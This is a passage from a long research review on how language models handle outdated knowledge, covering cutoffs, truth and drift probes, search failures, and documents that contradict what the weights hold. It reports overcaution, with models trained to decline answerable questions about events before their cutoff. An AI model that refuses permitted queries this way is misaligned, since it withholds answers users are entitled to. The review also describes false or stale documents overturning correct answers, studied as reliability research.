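| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers may first have trained it on text up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection of newer text.

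A changepoint doesn't necessarily mark a stage in one model's training. The algorithm placed the first changepoint on either 19 or 26 February 2023 for eleven models from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. It would be a strange coincidence if all of them had finished a stage of training at almost the same time. The developers may have used the same collections of web text, or the questions may become harder at that point. The uneven coverage is real either way.

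A model's score can also drop because it stops answering, even if it still has the information. Developers train models to decline questions about recent events, so the researchers counted refusals. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, instead attempted about two thirds of the questions about later events but averaged only 0.19 out of 2, so most of its answers were wrong.

Post-training seems to strongly affect how models respond to questions about events after their training. The original version of one Mistral model declined nearly every question about 2025 and got all fifteen of its attempts wrong. A version that other developers had trained further earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and no marks on 81% of them. The further training seems to have made the model less likely to decline, which mostly led to wrong answers. Size may also matter, since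 the smaller Gemma 3 model in the test declined 13% of the questions about later events, while the larger one declined 46%.

A stated cutoff is therefore a poor guide to whether a model knows about a particular event. *FutureBench* (November 2026) includes 1,827 questions about events that predate the stated cutoffs of all the models tested on them. The test still presents each question without any documents first, to find out which ones each model can answer.

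### Why models misstate their own cutoffs

Five of the six models in the table gave an earlier cutoff than their developers state. A model has no access to a record of its own training. Most of the text it learns from appeared before anyone had published its cutoff, and includes many statements by and about older models.

GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, almost three years before the date OpenAI states. Pęzik and colleagues think OpenAI may have trained the model to be very cautious, or that the model may assess itself badly. A simpler explanation is that it copied the date from ChatGPT replies, which people have posted widely online. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, gave the same month.

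Related experiments support the idea that models learn such statements late in training. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, what year it was. Before post-training, the smaller version gave different years for different wordings of the question, averaging 2011. After fine-tuning on sample conversations, it always answered 2023, the most frequent year in those conversations.

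Researchers also estimated what year a model takes to be the present without asking it for the date. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and compared the probabilities of past forms ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They took the first year for which the past forms were less likely as the model's present, based on its use of tense. For 13 models without post-training, this year was within about ten months of the true training cutoff on average. So the weights can contain fairly good information about when the training text ended, even in models that can't state the date reliably.

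### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an extreme case, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. The answers treat 2026 as the future, but the things in it come from the training text.

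Levine and colleagues measured how unexpected later events were to the model, using nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the New York Times. For each description, they calculated essentially the training loss divided by the description's length. This measure of surprise rose for events after 1930, most of all for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. New vocabulary probably accounts for some of the increase, since a model trained on text up to 1930 would assign a low probability to a sentence about a computer, however likely the event it described.

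Levine and colleagues set out to make a clean cutoff but didn't get one, because some documents in the collection had the wrong date and some old books had modern introductions or footnotes. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but an early version of the model still had information about Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The current version has information about some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though it also expresses doubts about a second world war. Perhaps the few leaked documents have little effect compared with the billions of tokens in which the war has not happened.

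Post-training introduced more modern influence into Talkie. The researchers first used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had a Claude model grade Talkie's replies, and the smaller version of Talkie began to answer in the style of modern online lists.

### Telling a model the date

The simplest remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, which often works. Suzgun and colleagues similarly stated the current date in their questions. On Google's developer forum, a user in the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* complained that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's chat product but gave the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, a site where developers try out models. Another user said this was expected, because the chat product has tools that can look up the date and the bare model doesn't.

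When van Adrichem and colleagues put a target year in the system prompt, the models stated that year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses moved to the target in only 1.7%. These were fairly small open models, and choosing "was" over "is" after a mention of a year is very different from denying a news report. Still, the result resembles what jefftk saw in a much larger model, which treated the correct date in its prompt as part of a scenario.

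Developers can also train a model to say that its information may be out of date. This prevents the model from inventing answers, but also makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined almost half the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, all of which preceded its stated cutoff. When the amount of training text declines gradually, an instruction tied to a single date will make the model decline too many questions on some subjects and too few on others.

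### Are denials becoming rarer?

A fair comparison would test each of the newest models on events as new to it as Maduro's capture was to ChatGPT in January. Asking about Maduro again would not work, because the training text of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 runs at least to the end of April 2026, and both could name the capture from their weights. *FutureBench* has the same drawback for these models, since its most recent events date from April 2026.

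The evidence from 2026 is mostly anecdotal. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), a blog post from April, reprints a long conversation in which ChatGPT kept denying Maduro's capture. In jefftk's examples from February, the disbelief appeared in the reasoning but seldom in the answer, so counting denials in answers would have missed most of it. Suzgun and colleagues measured accuracy well above the 70% to 80% that earlier systems with search had reached on comparable tests. Newer models also tend to be released sooner after their training cutoff than Gemini 3 Pro was, so there are fewer events for them to deny in their first weeks.

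However, fewer denials would not always be an improvement. Suzgun and colleagues also added subtle false premises to their questions, like those a user might introduce by misremembering a story. Chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% of the altered ones correctly, and the worst accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. A chatbot that agreed with whatever the user told it would never deny that Baker had replaced Adams, but it would also confirm that Davis had replaced Baker. A test that counts denials therefore needs to include invented events as well as real ones.

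## Whether a model internally separates true from false and current from expired

A model can distinguish things that its answers don't show. A model that writes "Adams heads the company" might have an internal state that marks the sentence as true, or as likely to have expired, even if the answer shows no sign of it. Researchers look for such states in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the text and choosing the next token. They began by comparing true sentences with false ones, and have more recently compared facts that still hold with facts that have changed.

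### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build a truth probe, researchers collect a few thousand sentences, label each one true or false, and run them through the model. They record the activations at one layer, or stage of the computation, usually at the last word. Information in these models flows only forward, so only the activations at the end can reflect the whole sentence. A linear probe turns this list of numbers, h, into a probability:

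p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The language model's weights do not change. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. They often report the result as an AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true sentence above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

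A high probe score shows that the activations contain information correlated with the labels, but not that the model believes anything. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) illustrate this with a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man predicts the opposite of whatever his uncle says, so his forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they aren't what his uncle thinks. A probe could likewise extract the truth from activations that the model uses for something else. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for an internal pattern to represent truth: it must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong. A probe's score is mainly evidence for the first condition.

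### The early truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 sentences about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning about one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger model from Meta and added a set of sentences about capitals. Their probes were right between 69% and 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer.

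Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On negated scientific facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the "n't" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original, so these probes seem to have partly done that. They then added the original scientific sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

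Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. They gave a probe pairs consisting of a sentence and its opposite. If p⁺ and p⁻ are its outputs for the two, training makes this quantity small:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a sentence and its negation. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every sentence. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, and slightly higher than those of the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could internally separate a true sentence from a false one and still write the false one.

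But truth does not appear in the formula. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one makes the total exactly zero. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes usually did roughly this. At one layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

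Levinstein and Herrmann think better training sentences would help only to a limited extent, because other properties correlate with truth. A probe might detect whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed", or "true or asserted in textbooks". The unlabelled method can't rule out such a property, because the probability that a sentence has it and the probability that it lacks it also add up to 1, as they do for truth. The labelled method can't rule them all out either, because researchers can only label sentences whose truth they can determine, and most of those are commonly believed.

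For outdated facts, the most troublesome of these properties is "true when people wrote the training text". Tripoli is in Libya whatever the year, so a probe trained on sentences like that can't learn to distinguish what is true now from what was true at the cutoff. We should expect it to still score "Adams heads the company" as true in December 2026.

Levinstein and Herrmann rejected the argument that a system built to predict words can't also keep track of what is true, because an investor who cares only about profit still forms beliefs about companies to make money. They add that accurate beliefs don't help with every task, and that for some tasks it is better to form none. So they regard whether models have beliefs as largely a question for experiments, and did not conclude that models lack them.

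### Typos, odd word order and translation

When a probe fails on negated sentences, the problem may be in the probe or in the activations. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by training probes on altered sentences as well as testing them on such sentences. If a probe trained this way still can't tell true from false, the information is probably missing from the activations or hard to extract. They trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

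Negation did not make the probes fail under these conditions. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found therefore came from the probes, and the activations did separate true negations from false ones.

Other alterations did reduce the separation. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the film character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unusual a sentence had become for a model, they used its perplexity:

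PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

u₁ to u_N are the sentence's tokens. Perplexity is the training loss averaged over the sentence and then exponentiated, so a perplexity of 20 means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. For a model with 8 billion weights, AUROC on simple sentences started at 0.96 or above and fell as perplexity rose. It fell about as fast on questions the model normally answers correctly. AUROC fell most steeply for the largest model, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Translation sharply reduced the separation between true and false sentences without raising perplexity.

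Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a shallow form, tied to familiar wording. Another explanation is that the model fails to work out what a garbled sentence means, in which case its knowledge of the subject could still be intact. This explanation fits the translations less well, because the model can handle French and Spanish. However, a machine translator may have introduced some mistakes.

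They also didn't test ordinary rewording, such as "The company's chief executive is Adams", because it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning but are unusual enough. Their results show that the separation between true and false depends on the form of the sentence, but not how much of it would remain under users' everyday rewording.

### A probe for facts that have changed

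In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect whether a fact has changed since the model's cutoff. They took dated histories of 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each history listed the successive heads of a government, coaches of a team, chairs of an organisation or owners of something. They turned these into 3,511 queries, such as "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?"

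They counted a fact as changed, or "drifted", if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026. By this rule, the fact of who leads Adams's company has drifted for a model whose training text ends in June 2025, but not for one whose training text ends in April 2026, after Baker took over.

The six models had 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, so they were small and old compared with the products of late 2026. Elbadry and colleagues recorded each model's activations as it began its answer. They trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, keeping all queries about the same fact in the same set so that the probe couldn't rely on memorised labels.

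The year in the question was a possible shortcut, since queries about drifted facts mostly concerned years after the cutoff. AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 with all years included, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with only years after the cutoff. Even among those years, a later one leaves more time for a fact to change, so the year might still have helped a little. But removing words about time from a set of test questions lowered the average only from 0.919 to 0.881.

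On the same task, methods based on confidence or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. These methods included the model's uncertainty about its first token, the agreement between several sampled answers, and the truth-probing methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues. Confidence is a poor guide because models can assign high confidence to an outdated name. In 31% of cases where a model named someone who had left the post before its cutoff, and the post had changed hands again since, its confidence was higher than for a typical correct answer.

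Elbadry and colleagues also checked whether the drift probe was only detecting correctness or uncertainty indirectly. A probe's numbers w define a direction in the space of activations, and the drift direction was nearly perpendicular to the correctness and uncertainty directions. This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The researchers got stronger evidence by removing those two directions from the activations and retraining the drift probe, which changed its AUROC by at most 0.002.

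When a model named a former coach, the probe's average score was positive if the team had changed coach since the cutoff and negative if it hadn't, so the probe doesn't simply react to old names. In an extension with 18 kinds of fact, a probe trained on 17 averaged 0.82 on the one left out.

### Expecting a change without having heard of it

Unless later text leaked into training, the weights reflect only what happened before the cutoff, so the probe can't detect the change itself. If two companies had identical records up to June 2025 and only one then replaced its chief executive, the probe would give them the same score and be wrong about one.

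The obvious candidate is an expectation of change. Football clubs replace coaches often, and a model trained on sports news could easily learn this. Elbadry and colleagues therefore compared the probe with a formula that uses only the past rate of change and ignores the model's activations:

s = 1 − exp[−ρ(t − τ)]

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff, τ is the cutoff and t is the date in the question. The same constant-rate calculation gave a 26% chance that Adams had left after a year and a half. The table gives the AUROC of both methods on the same queries, averaged over the six models.

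| Queries | Past rate of change | Drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
| Chair | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All four kinds together | 0.709 | 0.905 |
| Facts with no recorded change before the cutoff | 0.500 | 0.777 |

The first five rows cover the 92% of queries about facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. The formula gives all of the other 8% a score of zero, so it can't rank them. Using a list of dates, it still predicted expired facts better than every method based on the model's confidence or correctness.

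The probe detects more than past turnover, but the formula forecasts crudely because it assumes that the chance of a change is the same every year. A person who followed the news up to the cutoff would also consider how long someone had been in the post, when the next election was due, whether a coach was losing and whether an owner had announced a sale. All of that could be in the training text. Part of the probe's lead over the formula also comes from distinguishing between kinds of post. When Elbadry and colleagues scored each kind separately and averaged the results, the lead shrank from 0.196 to 0.139. To show that the probe detects something other than an expectation, they would need it to outperform a forecaster who had read everything the model had read.

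The probe also did better on facts that people write about more. Its AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts that appeared most often near dates or words like "former" in a large collection of web text, and 0.782 for the quarter that appeared least often near them. We would expect this if the signal comes from training text about a post and its occupants.

These models often had no correct knowledge of the facts that later changed, so it would be misleading to say that the probe finds expired knowledge. The label depends only on Wikidata's record, not on what the model had learned. Across the full set of queries, Llama 2's answers about drifted facts named the person who held the post at its cutoff 165 times and matched nobody in the record 864 times.

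An expectation of change would still be useful. A well-informed person who had been out of contact since June 2025 couldn't say whether Adams had left, but could guess fairly well which of a hundred chief executives had probably gone. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers. When the drift probe selected which answers to check, the system caught 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula, 45% for uncertainty about the first token and 20% for random selection. A product that searches only when the model seems unsure would therefore miss many outdated answers that the probe could have flagged.

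### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues give another argument that the signal belongs to the individual model. They asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that changed between the two models' cutoffs, so that each fact had drifted for the earlier model but not for the later one. The earlier model had the higher score with a probability between 0.975 and 0.998, even for a pair whose cutoffs were only three months apart. They reason that properties of the questions can't explain the difference, since both models received the same ones.

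But each model had its own probe, trained on labels for that model's cutoff. Different labels can produce different scores, so the difference tells us little about the models themselves. The rate-of-change formula, which uses no activations, would also usually give the earlier model a higher score, because more time has passed since its cutoff.

The scores don't share a scale either, so a score of 2 from one probe needn't mean the same as a score of 2 from another. An AUROC is still meaningful because it depends only on how one probe ranks facts for one model. Some of the comparisons involved as many as 985 of the 3,511 queries, and they probably included facts that the probes had seen in training with the correct labels.

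A useful control would compare the two models' scores on facts that changed before both cutoffs or never changed. If the earlier model also scored higher on those, the difference would come from the probes or the passage of time. As it stands, the test shows that each probe sorts facts correctly for its own model. This fits the idea of expectation, because the later model's training data includes Baker's appointment, and someone just appointed is less likely to leave soon.

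### Whether the signal affects the answer

According to Elbadry and colleagues, the models store the result of weighing up possible answers but don't use it when they answer. The confidence results support this. If the drift signal influenced the answers much, we would expect lower confidence on drifted facts, but confidence was hardly lower.

Their direct test is weaker evidence. Using questions about heads of government, they calculated the average difference between the activations for certain outdated answers and those for correct ones, then removed this direction from the activations. None of Llama 2's 300 answers changed, and fewer than 10% did for three other models. But the direction they removed was almost unrelated to the one the drift probe uses, sharing less than 2% of its variance on every model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether removing the drift signal itself would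 change the answers.

Adding the same direction at high strength made outdated names less likely in all five models tested, but it also disturbed correct and invented answers, so it seems to affect the competition between names in general. By Harding's conditions, the drift signal carries information, but these experiments give no good evidence that the models use it.

### One model, many current years

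If a model represented how old its information is, its answers about recent events should agree with each other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with 18 recurring facts, including the host of the latest Winter Olympics, the latest Nobel laureates and the chancellor of Germany. Each answer implies a range of years. For example, a model that names Pyeongchang as the latest Winter Olympics host answers as if the year were between 2018 and 2021.

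They asked about each fact in three ways, using two sizes of the OLMo 2 model before and after fine-tuning on sample conversations. None of the four versions gave answers that implied one consistent year. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff, around 2023, for 4% of the prompts. They gave a real but older answer for 81% and invented an answer for the rest. After fine-tuning, they declined to answer 54% of the prompts and gave the current answer for 25%.

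This seems to conflict with the drift probe, which sorted facts into changed and unchanged quite well. The two results come from different models and different kinds of evidence, but both could hold for a single model. A model could associate each fact with some likelihood of change without having a common date to compare them all with, just as a shopkeeper who has lost track of the date still knows that milk goes off before honey. The drift probe doesn't need the model to supply that date, because the researchers do so when they label each fact as changed or unchanged since the cutoff. A probe can also combine weak signals from thousands of activations, and these signals may have no visible effect on the model's answer.

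OLMo 2 internally distinguishes past from future, and this distinction affects what it writes. When van Adrichem and colleagues gave it sentence openings such as "In 1960 there", they found a single direction in its activations that encodes which tense the year calls for. Replacing one year's value along this direction with another's changed the verb to match, for instance from "was" to "will". Doing the same along a random direction had no systematic effect. There is no comparable evidence that a model uses what the drift probe detects.

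But the distinction depends on the written year rather than the event. When the prompt named an event without the year, the models favored the past tense for future events, such as the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, as well as for past ones, such as Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013. A model can therefore handle "In 2028 there will be" correctly and still fail to distinguish consistently between events that have happened and events that haven't.

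### Answering as of an earlier date

Researchers have also tested whether a model can answer as if its training had ended earlier. They mainly want to test forecasting on past events, which is fair only if the model can disregard what it has read about the outcomes. These tests also show how closely a model's stored facts are tied to dates.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three large models to assume an earlier cutoff and then asked three kinds of question. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time for direct factual questions, such as who was US president as of 2022. They also tested words whose meaning had changed. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The instruction worked about 70% of the time for these words, though any shift in the answer towards the older meaning counted as success.

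In the third kind of question, the later event was relevant but unmentioned. For example, with a 2018 cutoff, the correct year for the Tokyo Olympics is 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them hadn't happened yet. The instruction worked for only about 19% of these questions. When asked directly about a fact that had changed, the models could give the older version, but they rarely removed the consequences of the newer one from the rest of what they wrote. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of these questions, and OpenAI's o3 on about half.

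Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved on this by also prompting the model to restate its assumed cutoff in a sentence before answering and to recall relevant facts with their years. Together, these additions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.5% to 66.4% on a selection of the third kind of question. Asking it to think step by step instead lowered its accuracy to 25.1%, perhaps because the steps brought up events it was supposed to ignore. The same request made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before it answers.

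They also built a test from 900 historical events, dating from the thirteenth century to the present. The model had to say whether each event had ever occurred, given an assumed cutoff up to nine years before it. The two additions raised a Llama model's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the correct answer was always "No", so a model that denied everything would have scored 100%. The test would be more convincing if it also included events from before the assumed cutoff.

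The results on direct questions suggest that models store earlier names for each post as well as the latest, since they can retrieve an earlier one when the prompt supplies a date. Elbadry and colleagues found evidence of how this works using pairs of questions that differed only in the year and had different correct answers. When they copied activations from the run with one year into the run with the other, this restored most or all of the model's preference for the first year's answer. So these models use the year to choose among stored names, but they have no newer name to choose when the date falls after their training cutoff.

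### Shanahan's claim about internal mechanisms

Shanahan claims that no internal mechanism is sensitive to truth. If this means that a model's internal states don't differ between true and false sentences, the probes are strong evidence against it. They separate true from false sentences almost perfectly when the sentences are simple, and they can handle negation when they are trained on negated sentences.

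Models might still be separating what people often assert from what they rarely assert, rather than true from false. Haller and colleagues' probes did well above chance on a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. But a probe trained on those questions could have picked up differences in style between the true and false answers, and the dependence on familiar wording makes the objection hard to dismiss completely.

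The drift probe's score for Adams's company would have been the same if Adams had stayed, so the probe is no evidence against Shanahan's claim if the claim means that the mechanisms don't track later changes. But Shanahan's reason for the claim was that the model only predicts words, and Levinstein and Herrmann's example of an investor shows that this reason is insufficient.

A defender of Shanahan could still appeal to Harding's second condition and ask whether the model uses what the probes find. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that shifting a model's activations along directions found with truth probes made its answers more truthful, which suggests that such directions can at least influence what it writes. Elbadry and colleagues caution, citing earlier work, that an intervention can change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. There is therefore better evidence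 that models distinguish true from false internally than that they rely on this distinction when they answer.

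## Whether new text in the context overrides what the weights hold

Suppose a model's weights favour the answer "Adams" and a web page reports that Baker took over in March 2026. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show in fair detail how often a system fails to find such a page, and how often the model has the page in its context but still gives the old answer.

### From the question to the answer

A model with a search tool first has to decide to use it, and developers write instructions to influence that decision. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a system prompt extracted from OpenAI's o4-mini. The prompt requires a search for "any query that could benefit from up-to-date information", even a request to draw the current president, and whenever the model is at all uncertain that its knowledge is current.

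In *Look It Up*, which has since been updated with newer models, Kale (2025) asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 288 questions about the present, such as who currently heads a company. All the answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. According to the summary of Kale's results in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), the models ran searches on between 87.5% and 93.9% of the questions that needed a search.

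The model must then write a query. With at most two searches each, Kale's models answered between 61% and 71% of the questions correctly. When a separate program ran the search through Google, the same models got between 85% and 91% right. Kale attributes most of the failures to badly worded queries and poor choices of source.

A model's search query can include the outdated answer. Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, that it was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name along with "CEO" and "leadership", received 18 results, opened none of them and said that Chriss was chief executive. It cited an outdated article on the company's site. A search without Chriss's name might have been more likely to find Lores.

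Search results usually list titles and short extracts, called snippets, and the model chooses which pages to open. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs and warnings on drug labels. The model Luna was right on 93.5% of the plain questions it answered, although it opened no page in more than half of its searches. The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models the same ten results for each question, including a page with the current answer. Answers based on snippets alone were stale 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page.

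That comparison doesn't prove that reading helps, because models may open pages for easier questions. A more direct test suggests that it does. On 50 claims about sport, Google's Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the researchers put the same page in its prompt. A much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, still made 8 errors in 49 with the page in its prompt, down from 16. So Gemma followed the page when it was supplied, but often didn't open it otherwise.

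Finally, the model has to weigh pages that contradict each other. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 144 questions on fast-changing subjects. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of them correctly without search and 70.1% with it. To find the cause of a failure, the researchers ran the model again with only the documents that contained the answer. If it succeeded, they put back the other pages it had found. If it then failed again, those pages had caused the failure, even though the model also had the right evidence. This was the main problem for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

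Kale mostly blames earlier steps, as did Suzgun and colleagues in their test on BBC stories. The choice of questions probably explains the disagreement. In each question, Kale asked for one simple fact that a good search would find near the top of the results. Hu and colleagues included some questions that experts had written and revised until leading models failed. For an easy question, the main difficulty is finding a page, but a search on a hard one returns many pages that look relevant and aren't.

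Hu and colleagues also tested which pages mislead models most. Given only correct documents, GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%, and adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages about similar but different questions lowered it to 55.6%. When the mixture also included old articles with new dates and invented claims, accuracy fell to 43.1%, and to 34.0% once the researchers hid the web addresses. The models relied heavily on labels such as web addresses. Swapping the addresses of good and bad pages, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 23.6 percentage points, and swapping their dates lowered it by 7.3.

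Some of the apparent errors were in the researchers' own reference answers, and in 76% of those cases the correct answer had changed since someone wrote it down.

### Documents that contradict stored knowledge

In a real search, it is hard to tell whether a model missed a document or rejected its claim. Researchers therefore choose the claim and put the document directly into the context. Using this method, Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that models adopted the claim in a fluent false passage about 96% of the time. ClashEval, a 2024 test, measured how often false passages overrode correct answers and how often true passages corrected wrong ones.

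In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and 450 questions, mostly about films and books. Each question followed a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, and to about 71% for the best-known subjects.

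These figures are less alarming than they look, because a sentence followed by a question about it resembles a reading exercise, where the answer is expected to come from the text. Jeripity Venkata also changed the instruction for 100 of the questions. When told to answer only from the document, all five models tested gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave it 6.1% of the time and Claude 7.6%, though DeepSeek V3 still gave it 70.8% of the time. For GPT-5.5 and Claude, at least, the old answer was still available, and the false sentence had mostly changed which source they answered from.

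*FutureBench* uses a fairer instruction, which warns that the passage may be wrong and asks for the answer the model believes is correct. Each question comes with a true passage in one run and a false one in another, both written like news reports and about the same length. The older events in the table date from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' cutoffs, and the newer ones from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

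| Model | Older events: adopted the false answer | Older events: right with a true passage | Newer events: adopted the false answer | Newer events: right with a true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 85.8% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 84.2% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 77.4% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 82.9% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
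| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

On older events, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted most of the false passages, partly because they already knew more of the answers. Without any passage, GPT-5.1 could answer 1,422 of 1,825 older questions, while DeepSeek-V3 could answer only 749. On newer events, where no model could answer more than 10% of the questions unaided, false passages were about as persuasive as true ones. The models can hardly be faulted for this, since the passages had no named source and a person who had missed the news would also have had little reason to doubt them.

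Asking a model to check the passage can make it more likely to adopt false answers. One prompt told models to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then either to answer from it or to give no answer, which left no option to answer from their own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers on older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and its accuracy with true passages fell to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had given up for false ones.

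That second prompt would be a poor choice for Adams's company, because there the weights are wrong and the document is right. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested both this case and the reverse by having seven models judge whether claims were true. They first asked each model about a claim several times without evidence, and counted it as confident if its verdict never changed. When DeepSeek-V3 was confident and right, it kept its verdict against false evidence 71.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the small Llama 3 8B. Accurate evidence corrected DeepSeek-V3 only 40.8% of the time when it was confident and wrong, compared with 67.0% when it was unsure and wrong. So a model that is sure of Adams may be harder to correct than one that is unsure.

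A document can also be older than the model's own information. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. For example, American courts deferred to federal agencies on unclear laws for forty years, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2024. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without help and added one genuine but outdated document. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, rising to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the model to follow the document. In a separate test of GPT-5.5, an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

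Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, but this is weaker evidence than it appears that new text overrides what the weights hold. The models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the document often matched what they would have written without it.

Walters and colleagues looked for signs of this conflict inside three open-weight models. They gave each model a player's current Wikipedia page and estimated, at every layer, how strongly the activations favoured his old and new clubs. When Qwen3 8B wrongly named the old club, the activations typically favoured the new one in the upper layers until the old one overtook it near the end. The page therefore affected the computation but did not determine the answer. However, the prompt also contained a line that named the old club as his current one, so the context as well as the weights may have supported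 the old answer.

### The same report on two different dates

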